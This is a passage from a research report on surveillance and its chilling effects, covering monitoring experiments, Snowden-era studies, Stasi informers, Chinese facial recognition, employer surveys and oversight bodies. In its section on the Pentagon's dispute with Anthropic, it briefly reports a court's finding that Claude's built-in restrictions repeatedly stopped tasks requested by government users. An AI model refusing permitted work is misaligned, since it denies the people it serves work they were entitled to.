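The last of the four experiments tested this difference. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either an AI or a person reviewed their calls. When the review was meant to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 out of 7 with the AI and 4.92 with the person, a gap that chance could explain. When the review was meant to help them improve, it averaged 4.34 with the AI. Changing the purpose made three times as much difference as replacing the AI with a human. However,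 these people only imagined the job, and many would probably not believe an employer who promised never to use the recordings against them.

More recent work has added little evidence on AI that actually watches people. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review from August 2026, also concludes that workers react worse when monitoring signals distrust or automatic punishment. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gave some writers a realistic warning that an AI detector would check their text. Because the other writers also knew they were in a study, the design isolates the effect of the warning. But nobody faced a penalty for using AI, and the writers couldn't know what a detector would flag, so the threat was much weaker than the one a student faces in an exam.

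### Lawful acts that people avoid

The experiments so far mostly measure work and dishonesty. A chilling effect discourages people from doing things they are entitled to do. The best-known experiment on it is *Under Surveillance* (2016), by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State. Some first read a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors what citizens do online. Everyone then reported their own view, what they thought most Americans believed, and how willing they would be to comment on or share the post.

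The reminder had the most effect on people who considered the surveillance justified, who became less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. This counts against the view that people who accept surveillance are unaffected by it. The average effect on a whole group can also hide a large effect on those with minority opinions. However, Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, and the hidden-costs experiments suggest that such answers can differ from what people do when something is at stake.

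*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) measured actual choices in an experiment where 220 Americans completed 50 rounds of a task with advice from an AI. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer in a randomly chosen round was correct, and all expected a short video call with a researcher afterwards. Half also learned that the researcher would review how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

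The review could not affect the bonus, and following the advice broke no rule. Even so, the people who expected a review ignored more of the advice, because a stranger might think less of them for following it, and they performed worse. Office software that records how often staff consult an AI could have the same effect, although in this experiment the monitor was a person and the subject was not political.

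### Stress and performance across many studies

Single experiments on monitoring are small enough to mislead, so it helps to combine them. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools 233 results from 70 samples and reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
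|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the others. Most monitored employees would hardly notice the difference, but in a firm of 10,000 it would still affect several hundred people.

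The result for performance does more damage to employers' case, since many of them justify monitoring by saying that it makes people work better. Siegel and colleagues had expected a benefit and found none. The figure for counterproductive behaviour, which includes wasting resources and working less than agreed, fits Thiel's account better than it fits the restaurant study. But it draws on surveys as well as experiments, and employers may monitor more where behaviour is already bad. It also combines very different systems, so a program that catches a particular theft can work even if monitoring in general doesn't improve conduct.

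Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Employers therefore have a selfish reason to explain what a system is for, and to stop collecting data whose purpose they can't explain.

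### Why the results conflict

A simple model can reconcile the restaurants with Thiel's experiment. It is close to the one that Pierce and colleagues use, with the addition that monitoring may also weaken conscience. Suppose a person steals when

*G* > *p* × *F* + *m*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the cost of the punishment, and *m* the discomfort of doing wrong, expressed in money. Monitoring raises *p*, but if Thiel is right, it also lowers *m*.

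Suppose a waiter could pocket $20 but would lose $500 if caught. Without monitoring, the chance of being caught (*p*) is 2 percent and the discomfort of stealing (*m*) is equivalent to losing $8. The expected cost is $18, so the waiter steals. If monitoring raises *p* to 10 percent and halves *m* to $4, the expected cost rises to $54 and the waiter stays honest. In an online experiment, a person with the same $8 of discomfort could gain $5 by cheating and faces no punishment. That person stays honest without monitoring, but cheats when monitoring reduces the discomfort to $4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how weakening someone's conscience can lead to cheating when no punishment is there to deter it.

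The model also explains the stolen coins. Checking for mistakes didn't make a thief more likely to get caught, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce theft. By the same reasoning, an employer who collects everything but investigates hardly anything could make staff feel distrusted while leaving thieves fairly safe. Similarly, hidden monitoring can catch a thief but can't deter one who doesn't know about it.

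The threat of punishment can also deter lawful behaviour. If an employee thinks contacting a union could lose them a promotion, *F* is large even though the act is legal. Experiments without real penalties may therefore understate both how well monitoring deters theft and how much it discourages dissent. Siegel and colleagues found signs of such a gap, with laboratory studies probably underestimating how much monitoring affects stress and job satisfaction in real workplaces.

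Participants might also guess an experiment's purpose and behave as they think the researchers want, though this may be a smaller problem than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results.

Changes over time are a harder problem. The theme-park students worked for minutes, while the effect in the restaurants was still growing in the third month, and people who are monitored for years may get used to it or learn to evade it. These experiments also don't test what an institution later does with its records. Researchers usually promise participants confidentiality, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let anyone store ten years of employees' messages and then give them to a new chief executive who wanted to know who had opposed the takeover.

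## Population studies and surveys: self-censorship, trust and protest

Experiments on monitoring last minutes or months, but a government or employer may watch people for decades. Researchers cannot randomly assign a whole country to long-term surveillance, so they look for natural experiments, in which an event or boundary exposed some people to more surveillance, or made them more aware of it, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

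As in the restaurant study, the estimate depends on a comparison group. After a newspaper reveals a surveillance programme, for example, researchers might compare the change in searches for "dirty bomb" with the change in searches for "suspension bridge". The estimate would be wrong if something else, such as the end of a terrorism trial, had reduced only the searches for "dirty bomb".

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

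On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents. Some of them described PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The agency had been doing this for years, but many more people learned about it that month.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security listed under terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "dirty bomb". Reading them is legal. They attracted 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before the disclosures and another to those after, using the equation

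views = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *s*,

where *t* counts the months from the start, *after* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, and *s* counts the months since the disclosures. The number *c* is the sudden jump or fall, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend.

Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its readership. For the other 47 articles, views fell suddenly by 693,617, or about 24 percent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop and fell by about 26,000 a month after it. With Hamas included, the sudden fall was over 30 percent, but the trend did not change significantly.

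Many people read less of everything on Wikipedia that June, so the comparison groups matter as much as the main result.

| Articles | Estimated change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 terrorism articles | −24% |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Subtracting the general fall in traffic leaves a drop of roughly 10 percent that the disclosures might explain. News stories mostly used the larger drop, before this adjustment. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, reported that traffic had "plummeted almost 30 percent".

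The 19 percent fall for articles about security agencies is a problem for the chilling-effect explanation, because Penney had expected those articles to be unaffected. The fall was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it differed from the 26 percent fall for terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's, the falls were 25 percent for terrorism articles and 7 percent for security agency articles, which better supports a chilling effect.

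### The dispute in court

Penney's findings became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to dispute them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013, and concluded that the disclosures could not have caused those articles' views to decline.

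This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an article can have its best month in January 2012, when its subject is in the news, and still lose readers in June 2013 because people are afraid to read it. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the 95 percent confidence band around Penney's lines. But such a band shows the uncertainty about where the line lies, and it isn't meant to contain 95 percent of the individual months.

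The timing is a more serious problem. Salzberg (2019) objects in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that total views peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the public knew about PRISM. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, which could have led many people to read articles about terrorism.

A temporary surge just before the disclosures would distort the results of Penney's method. For example, articles might get exactly 100 views a month for 15 months, then 120 in April, 110 in May and 100 again in June. A straight line fitted to the first 17 months would slope upwards because of the high values in April and May, and would predict about 107 views for June. The method would therefore show a sudden fall of 6 percent, even though readership had only returned to normal.

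*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) tested whether a break in March, April or May would fit better than one in June. The test left out each month in turn and predicted it from the others. The June model had smaller errors in 46 of 48 comparisons. That is decent evidence against an earlier permanent break, but every model had only one break, so the test didn't rule out a brief surge in April followed by a return to normal.

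Penney's better answer to the objections rests on how sensitive the articles were. Salzberg had illustrated the objections with the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which have many readers but which survey respondents did not consider especially sensitive. If fear caused the decline, it should be clearest for the articles people would least like the government to see them reading. Penney found a significant fall in June for the 23 most sensitive articles as a group, and for "car bomb", "dirty bomb" and "improvised explosive device" individually. However, bombs were also the subject most affected by the news from Boston, so this result can't fully separate the two explanations.

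The claim that the effect lasted is harder to defend. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could produce a gradual decline without anyone reading less, although it would not explain a sudden fall in one month. Penney compared the articles' trend with Wikipedia's overall trend, which kept rising, but the overall figures included phones.

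Salzberg collected page views from 2015 to 2018 and found no long-term decline. Penney objected that these data included views from phones. After adjusting for this, Salzberg still found page views at about their 2012 to 2014 levels. So the study makes a short-term chilling effect plausible, probably well below 30 percent, but doesn't establish a permanent one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's case in February 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

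### Google searches in eleven countries

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied the same event using a different comparison. They collected weekly Google data for 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners throughout 2013. Some terms came from a Homeland Security list, some from volunteers asked to name embarrassing subjects, and the rest from Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term, or about 21 workers per term. The workers judged, among other things, how likely a search was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

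The analysis compared searches for risky and harmless terms before and after 6 June, adjusting for each term's usual popularity and for weekly fluctuations. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, searches that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points more than other searches in the United States and by 1.9 points more elsewhere. Searches likely to cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States. Perhaps people abroad worried that an American agency could see their private lives, but the data can't show why they searched less.

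Marthews and Tucker found no significant effect when they reran the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, so the fall was probably not seasonal. They also limited the analysis to the five weeks on either side of the real date, a window that began in early May, after the Boston bombing. The American fall was nearly as large as in the full-year data, though less precisely measured. The bombing is therefore a less convincing explanation here than it is for Wikipedia, although interest in terrorism may still have been fading in May.

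The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The 2015 version of the paper reports roughly 10 percent, while Penney cites 5 percent from another version. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistics blog post about an early draft, described a "small but definite" change in the United States and none in other countries. It called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". A later draft reports the change in ten more countries, and that result deserves some caution because it was absent from the earlier draft.

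Google's data also measure only each term's share of all searches, so they can't be used to count how many searches disappeared. The Homeland Security list includes words like "agriculture", and its terms were rated, on average, only 1.6 out of 5 for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government. Some people may have moved to search engines that promise not to track them, but the best known of these, DuckDuckGo, had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

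The search data end that December, so they can't show how long the effect lasted either. Penney cites research on Microsoft's Bing in which people's new privacy habits "faded quickly".

For a democracy, even a small and temporary fall matters somewhat, because voters need to read about terrorism to judge a government's policy on it. Neither study can show whether a few people stopped reading altogether or many read slightly less. The results suggest that publicity about surveillance can chill people more than the surveillance itself. Hidden monitoring by an employer can still do harm, because staff may find out all at once, as the public did in 2013, and unlike most Wikipedia readers they can lose their jobs.

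### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had well over 100,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. They reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes relatives. Some places had many more informers than others, so researchers can look for effects long after the surveillance ended in 1989.

Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, and that distrust might have lasted even without the informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) dealt with this problem in two ways in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*.

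First, they compared counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Two neighbouring counties might have similar farms, factories and churches, but belong to different districts, one where the Stasi office recruited 5 informers per 1,000 residents and one where it recruited 3. If nothing else changes sharply at the border, a later difference in trust probably comes from the difference in spying.

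But local conditions, such as public opinion, could still have affected how many informers the Stasi recruited in a county. The second method, instrumental variables, therefore uses only the variation in informer density that came from how the Stasi was organised. It works only if these administrative differences affected later trust and income through spying alone.

Where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted both each other and institutions less after reunification. Lichter and colleagues also found lower incomes, less self-employment and more exposure to unemployment. These economic effects are plausible because starting a business often depends on trusting a partner, a lender or an official. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), also reported fewer patents and larger population losses. It estimated the economic effects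 differently, by comparing each county with itself over time. Both methods linked more informers to more unemployment and less self-employment, which makes those two findings more credible.

The population losses complicate the results on trust. If the most trusting and ambitious residents left heavily watched counties, average trust there would fall even if nobody's opinions changed. Their departure would still harm the county, but the fall in trust would not be evidence that surveillance had made individuals distrustful. District leaders may also have differed in how they ran schools, police or factories, and a border comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to informers.

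People may have lost trust because of the spying itself or because they later learned about it. Germany opened the Stasi's files to its victims in the early 1990s, and some discovered that a friend or spouse had informed on them. Surveillance is the ultimate cause under both explanations, but the second suggests that its harm can increase after it ends.

These findings don't transfer easily to office software. The Stasi relied on informers who knew their targets, and the state could imprison those targets or end their careers. A program that reads email doesn't make colleagues spy on each other, so it might damage their trust in each other less while still reducing their trust in the employer. The closest parallel in a firm would be a scheme that rewarded staff for reporting each other's opinions. The study is more relevant to governments, because it suggests that abolishing a surveillance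 agency doesn't quickly repair the damage.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The East German study measured the effects that remained after surveillance ended. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined whether ongoing surveillance helps a government stay in power. They combined news-based records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with about three million government purchasing contracts, and identified the contracts for facial recognition.

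Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area, along with more of the high-resolution cameras that the software needs. This timing fits better with the theory that officials expand surveillance to avoid blame than with the theory that low costs drive the expansion.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because officials bought the technology where they already expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which officials cannot control. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in pouring rain.

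The researchers found that good weather led to less additional unrest where the authorities had already invested more in facial recognition technology. To use invented numbers, good weather might normally raise the number of protests in an area from 10 to 14, but only from 10 to 11 in an area that had already bought a lot of the technology. The smaller increase suggests that the technology, or something that came with it, discouraged people who would otherwise have protested.

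Camera purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random. An area that bought cameras may also have hired more police, arrested organisers or censored more posts, and any of these could have weakened the link between weather and protest. The researchers checked whether differences such as local wealth could explain the result, but no check can cover everything a police force does. Their measure of protest also relies on news reports, so if the authorities became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show fewer protests than there were.

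The study also can't distinguish people who stayed home out of fear from people the police had already detained. Only staying home out of fear is a chilling effect in the strict sense, though fear and detention both help a government suppress opposition.

The firms that supplied the technology also benefited. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases help firms improve their AI, and better AI helps prevent unrest. Their study is the strongest statistical evidence so far that AI surveillance can entrench those who already hold power.

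The study comes from a state with no independent courts or competitive elections to restrain the police. A democracy could also make a large purchase after a frightening event, but a judge or a new government could interrupt the cycle. An employer might likewise buy monitoring software after a strike. The study doesn't show that employers do this or that the software would prevent the next strike, but it does suggest testing whether firms buy more monitoring tools after labour disputes than after thefts.

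### Surveys of people who believe they are watched

Surveys can cover people whose behaviour leaves no convenient record, but they depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 22 percent of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the Snowden disclosures. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17 percent said they had changed how they used search engines.

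Writers reported a stronger reaction. According to Marthews and Tucker, 28 percent of the members who answered a 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, said they had censored themselves. Writers who were angry about surveillance may have been more likely to reply, and writers in general have more reason than most people to research sensitive subjects.

Believing that the government is watching doesn't always change behaviour. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans that Keller describes, 70.7 percent believed the government monitored Muslims' activities online, but 89.1 percent said they had not changed their own online behaviour. Some may have had nothing they wanted to hide, and others may already have been careful. People who fear surveillance may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they do, so surveys could understate its effect on the people it affects most.

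### How many workers employers monitor

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90 percent of the American firms used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers across the European Union for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025). A little over a third said their employer digitally monitored their working hours, and a similar share said it monitored when they entered and left the workplace.

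These results are compatible. The OECD counted firms and included software that only gives instructions, such as a program that assigns shifts. The Joint Research Centre counted workers and asked about specific kinds of monitoring. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each. If only the large firm monitors staff, and it monitors all of them, 10 percent of firms use monitoring but 91 percent of workers are monitored. If every firm monitors one employee in ten, 100 percent of firms use monitoring but 10 percent of workers are monitored.

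Workers also can't report monitoring they don't know about. If employers monitor 60 percent of workers and only half of those know it, a perfectly conducted survey will find that only 30 percent are monitored. Managers, too, may not know what monitoring the IT department has switched on.

The definition of digital monitoring matters even more for this subject, because it can cover door badges, keystroke recorders and models that read messages for signs of disloyalty. Door badges are common and fairly harmless. Neither survey measures how many employers use models to look for disloyalty, so a headline figure of 90 percent is almost no evidence of how common the most intrusive systems are. GAO has reviewed research and public comments on workplace surveillance, which help identify its possible effects but don't provide a national count either.

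The reasons employers give are also hard to compare. A time clock can help with payroll, compliance with working-hours law, productivity and fraud, and a manager who has to choose one reason will probably pick the most respectable. Surveys would be more informative if they asked about the purpose of each tool rather than why a firm monitors in general. The most useful design would ask managers why they collect each kind of data, then ask employees what has happened to them because of it.

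### Stress, distrust and silence

In the American Psychological Association's *2023 Work in America Survey*, 56 percent of workers who knew their employer monitored them with technology typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of other workers. That gap of 16 percentage points is about twice the one implied by the pooled studies of Siegel and colleagues.

Some of the difference in stress probably comes from the jobs themselves. Call centres and warehouses monitor heavily and would be stressful even if they didn't. Stressed workers may also pay more attention to the cameras. A study that followed the same people before and after their employer introduced monitoring would be a better test than one that compared different workers at one moment.

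Interviews can help explain how general distrust turns into silence, but they are personal accounts and can't establish how often this happens. In 2025, for example, federal employees told reporters that they feared AI scanning, and that fear could have kept them quiet even if the scanning never took place.

A parliamentary committee in Victoria, Australia, collected evidence on workplace surveillance from unions, employers and researchers before reporting in 2025. Unlike many newspaper interviews, such an inquiry can question witnesses and hear both sides. But the unions and employers that gave evidence were not a random sample of workplaces. Unions tend to hear from members with a complaint, and employers have reason to present their monitoring as moderate.

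The United States used to have a much better source on its own government, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, a survey of executive branch staff about their work and managers. More than 600,000 people answered it in 2024. For years it included a question on whether employees could report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. That question is close to an ideal measure of one kind of chilling effect, because such reporting is lawful and helps to expose fraud.

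In August 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, cancelled that year's employee survey and said it would revise the questions. A 2003 law still required agencies to survey their staff every year, but separate surveys with different questions can't replace a common one, since a change in the answers might only reflect a change in the wording.

The 2025 survey was cancelled in the same year that anxiety about monitoring spread through several agencies. Its results would have let researchers compare agencies that introduced new monitoring with those that didn't, and check whether fear of reprisal rose faster in the first group. Mass dismissals and resignations that year would have made the comparison difficult, because frightened employees may have left before they could answer. Without the results, researchers can't attempt it for that year, and asking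 people later how they felt would be a poor substitute.

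## Contracts, laws and oversight bodies: who controls the systems

Control over a monitoring system consists of five powers: choosing whom to watch, setting the threshold for an alert, seeing the results, changing the system's purpose, and auditing the people who run it. An organisation can divide these powers or leave them all with the same few people. The table compares an American firm without a union, a US federal agency, and a German firm with a works council (a body employees elect to represent them).

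| Power | American private firm | US federal agency | German firm with a works council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | Management | Agency leaders, within the law and presidential orders | Management, within its agreement with the council |
| Set thresholds | Management, often using the supplier's defaults | Agency staff or contractors | Management, within the agreement |
| See results | Anyone management authorises | Agency staff, and other agencies where the law allows | People named in the agreement |
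| Change the purpose | Management | Agency leaders after public notice, or Congress | Management and the council together |
| Audit the watchers | Management's own auditors | Inspector general, Congress and the courts | The council and the data protection authority |

Courts and regulators can intervene when an American firm monitors its employees, but usually only after someone complains, and employees can't complain about monitoring they haven't noticed.

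German employers need the works council's consent before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. The statute refers to devices "designed" to monitor, but the courts apply it to any technology that can, including ordinary office software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. When the technology involves AI, the council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. A council could, for example, refuse to let a firm connect performance reviews to its insider-risk software. But the law helps only where employees have elected a council, and most small German firms have none.

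### Whether a supplier can refuse

Few employers or agencies build their own monitoring systems, so suppliers also have some control. Microsoft sells the office software many people work with, the cloud storage that holds their files and the tools their employers use to monitor them. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure.

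A supplier with that much of the market can sometimes stop a use it objects to. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms by disabling some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. It acted only because it had learned from the Guardian's reporting that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the newspaper, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

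A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what can happen when a supplier refuses a government's contract terms. It was partly about mass surveillance, though not about fraud or insider threats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

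Courts have since ruled both for and against the designation. In August Rita Lin, a judge in California, called it "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But she ruled that it could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. A senior Pentagon official replied that the label still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

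On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case concerning a 2018 supply-chain security law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

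On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law.

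On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other suppliers to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon presented using several suppliers as a way to avoid depending on one. Using several is sensible, given that an official had conceded in February that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

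Having more suppliers also makes it less likely that a refusal will stop anything. Suppose each of *k* suppliers would independently refuse a certain use with probability *r*. The customer is stuck only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is

*r*ᵏ.

If *r* is 50 percent, a single supplier blocks the use half the time, but eight suppliers block it only 1 time in 256, because all eight would have to refuse. The real number of alternatives is below eight, since some of these companies mainly sell computing power or chips. With four capable model makers, the chance would be 1 in 16. An employee who refuses an improper order may be able to expose it, but a supplier that refuses may lose the contract to a competitor. Competition, which normally limits the power of large companies, therefore gives the government more power here.

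The suppliers' decisions aren't independent either. According to Axios, one person involved acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic had usefully set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

The companies accepted an "any lawful use" clause, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Under such a clause, the customer decides what the system is used for, as long as the use is legal. If the law becomes more permissive, the customer can do more without renegotiating the contract. A good argument for this arrangement is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's chief executive, and that an army can't rely on a tool its maker may restrict during an operation. The argument depends on whether the law forbids the worst uses and whether anyone can enforce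 it.

### What "mass domestic surveillance" leaves out

The Pentagon's technology chief argued that the contract needed no extra term because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* replies that whether they do depends on what counts as surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location history from a phone company, and in June 2026 it extended the requirement to shorter periods. But federal agencies maintain that they may buy similar data from brokers without a warrant.

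In 2020, the technology site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In 2024, the House passed a bill to ban government purchases of data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate didn't take it up.

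A contract that bans "mass domestic surveillance" may therefore still allow a model to search purchased records of Americans' movements and reading. According to Just Security, OpenAI has said that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, which may be true under the government's definition. The article shows that a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law has a gap, though not that the Pentagon has used any of the eight companies' models to search such records.

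Internal rules also leave much to the agencies' discretion. A 2024 policy calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data but lets each agency decide which data are sensitive. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security with a less detailed memorandum, which requires respect for civil liberties without specifying how to ensure it. More detailed rules were due in September.

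### Inspectors general

Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency they audit. They could check whether an agency had used an anti-fraud database for other purposes, or whether its insider-threat team had searched for critics of the agency's leaders.

Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes agreed that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because losing 30 days of work was not "irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. A law that requires notice and reasons can delay a dismissal but can't prevent it, and this ruling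 leaves little penalty for ignoring the law.

CREW, a campaign group that opposes many of Trump's policies, describes in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* how the White House budget office also cut off money to the inspectors general's joint council. Many of the websites and hotlines the council hosts for reporting fraud went offline. Legis1 reports that the office restored the money in November 2025.

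The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department shrank by 19 percent between the end of 2024 and July 2026, and the offices produced fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. Public Citizen, a campaign group, argues that most of the replacements are of questionable independence. That judgement about individuals is harder to verify than vacancies or staff numbers.

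One acting inspector general sees it differently, calling this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the government's focus on fraud (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"*). Both accounts may be right, since an office can pursue dishonest claimants and contractors energetically while paying less attention to its own agency's leaders. Only scrutiny of those leaders would reveal that an agency was misusing a monitoring system.

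### The privacy board and the removal cases

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes and can see classified material. In 2014 it examined the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Outsiders could not have shown that the programme hardly worked, because they lacked the board's access. Congress ended bulk collection the following year.

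In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, two short of a quorum (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their dismissals illegal. He reasoned that letting the president fire members at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). On 1 July an appeals court suspended his ruling (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*,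 2025).

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, ruling that Congress can't protect the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, from dismissal by the president. Christakis, Propp and Swire point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the court left several exceptions. One is that a body which only investigates and informs, in aid of Congress, exercises no executive power and may be independent. The privacy board mostly investigates and advises, so it has a better claim to independence than the trade commission had, although it advises the president as well as Congress. The board's case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

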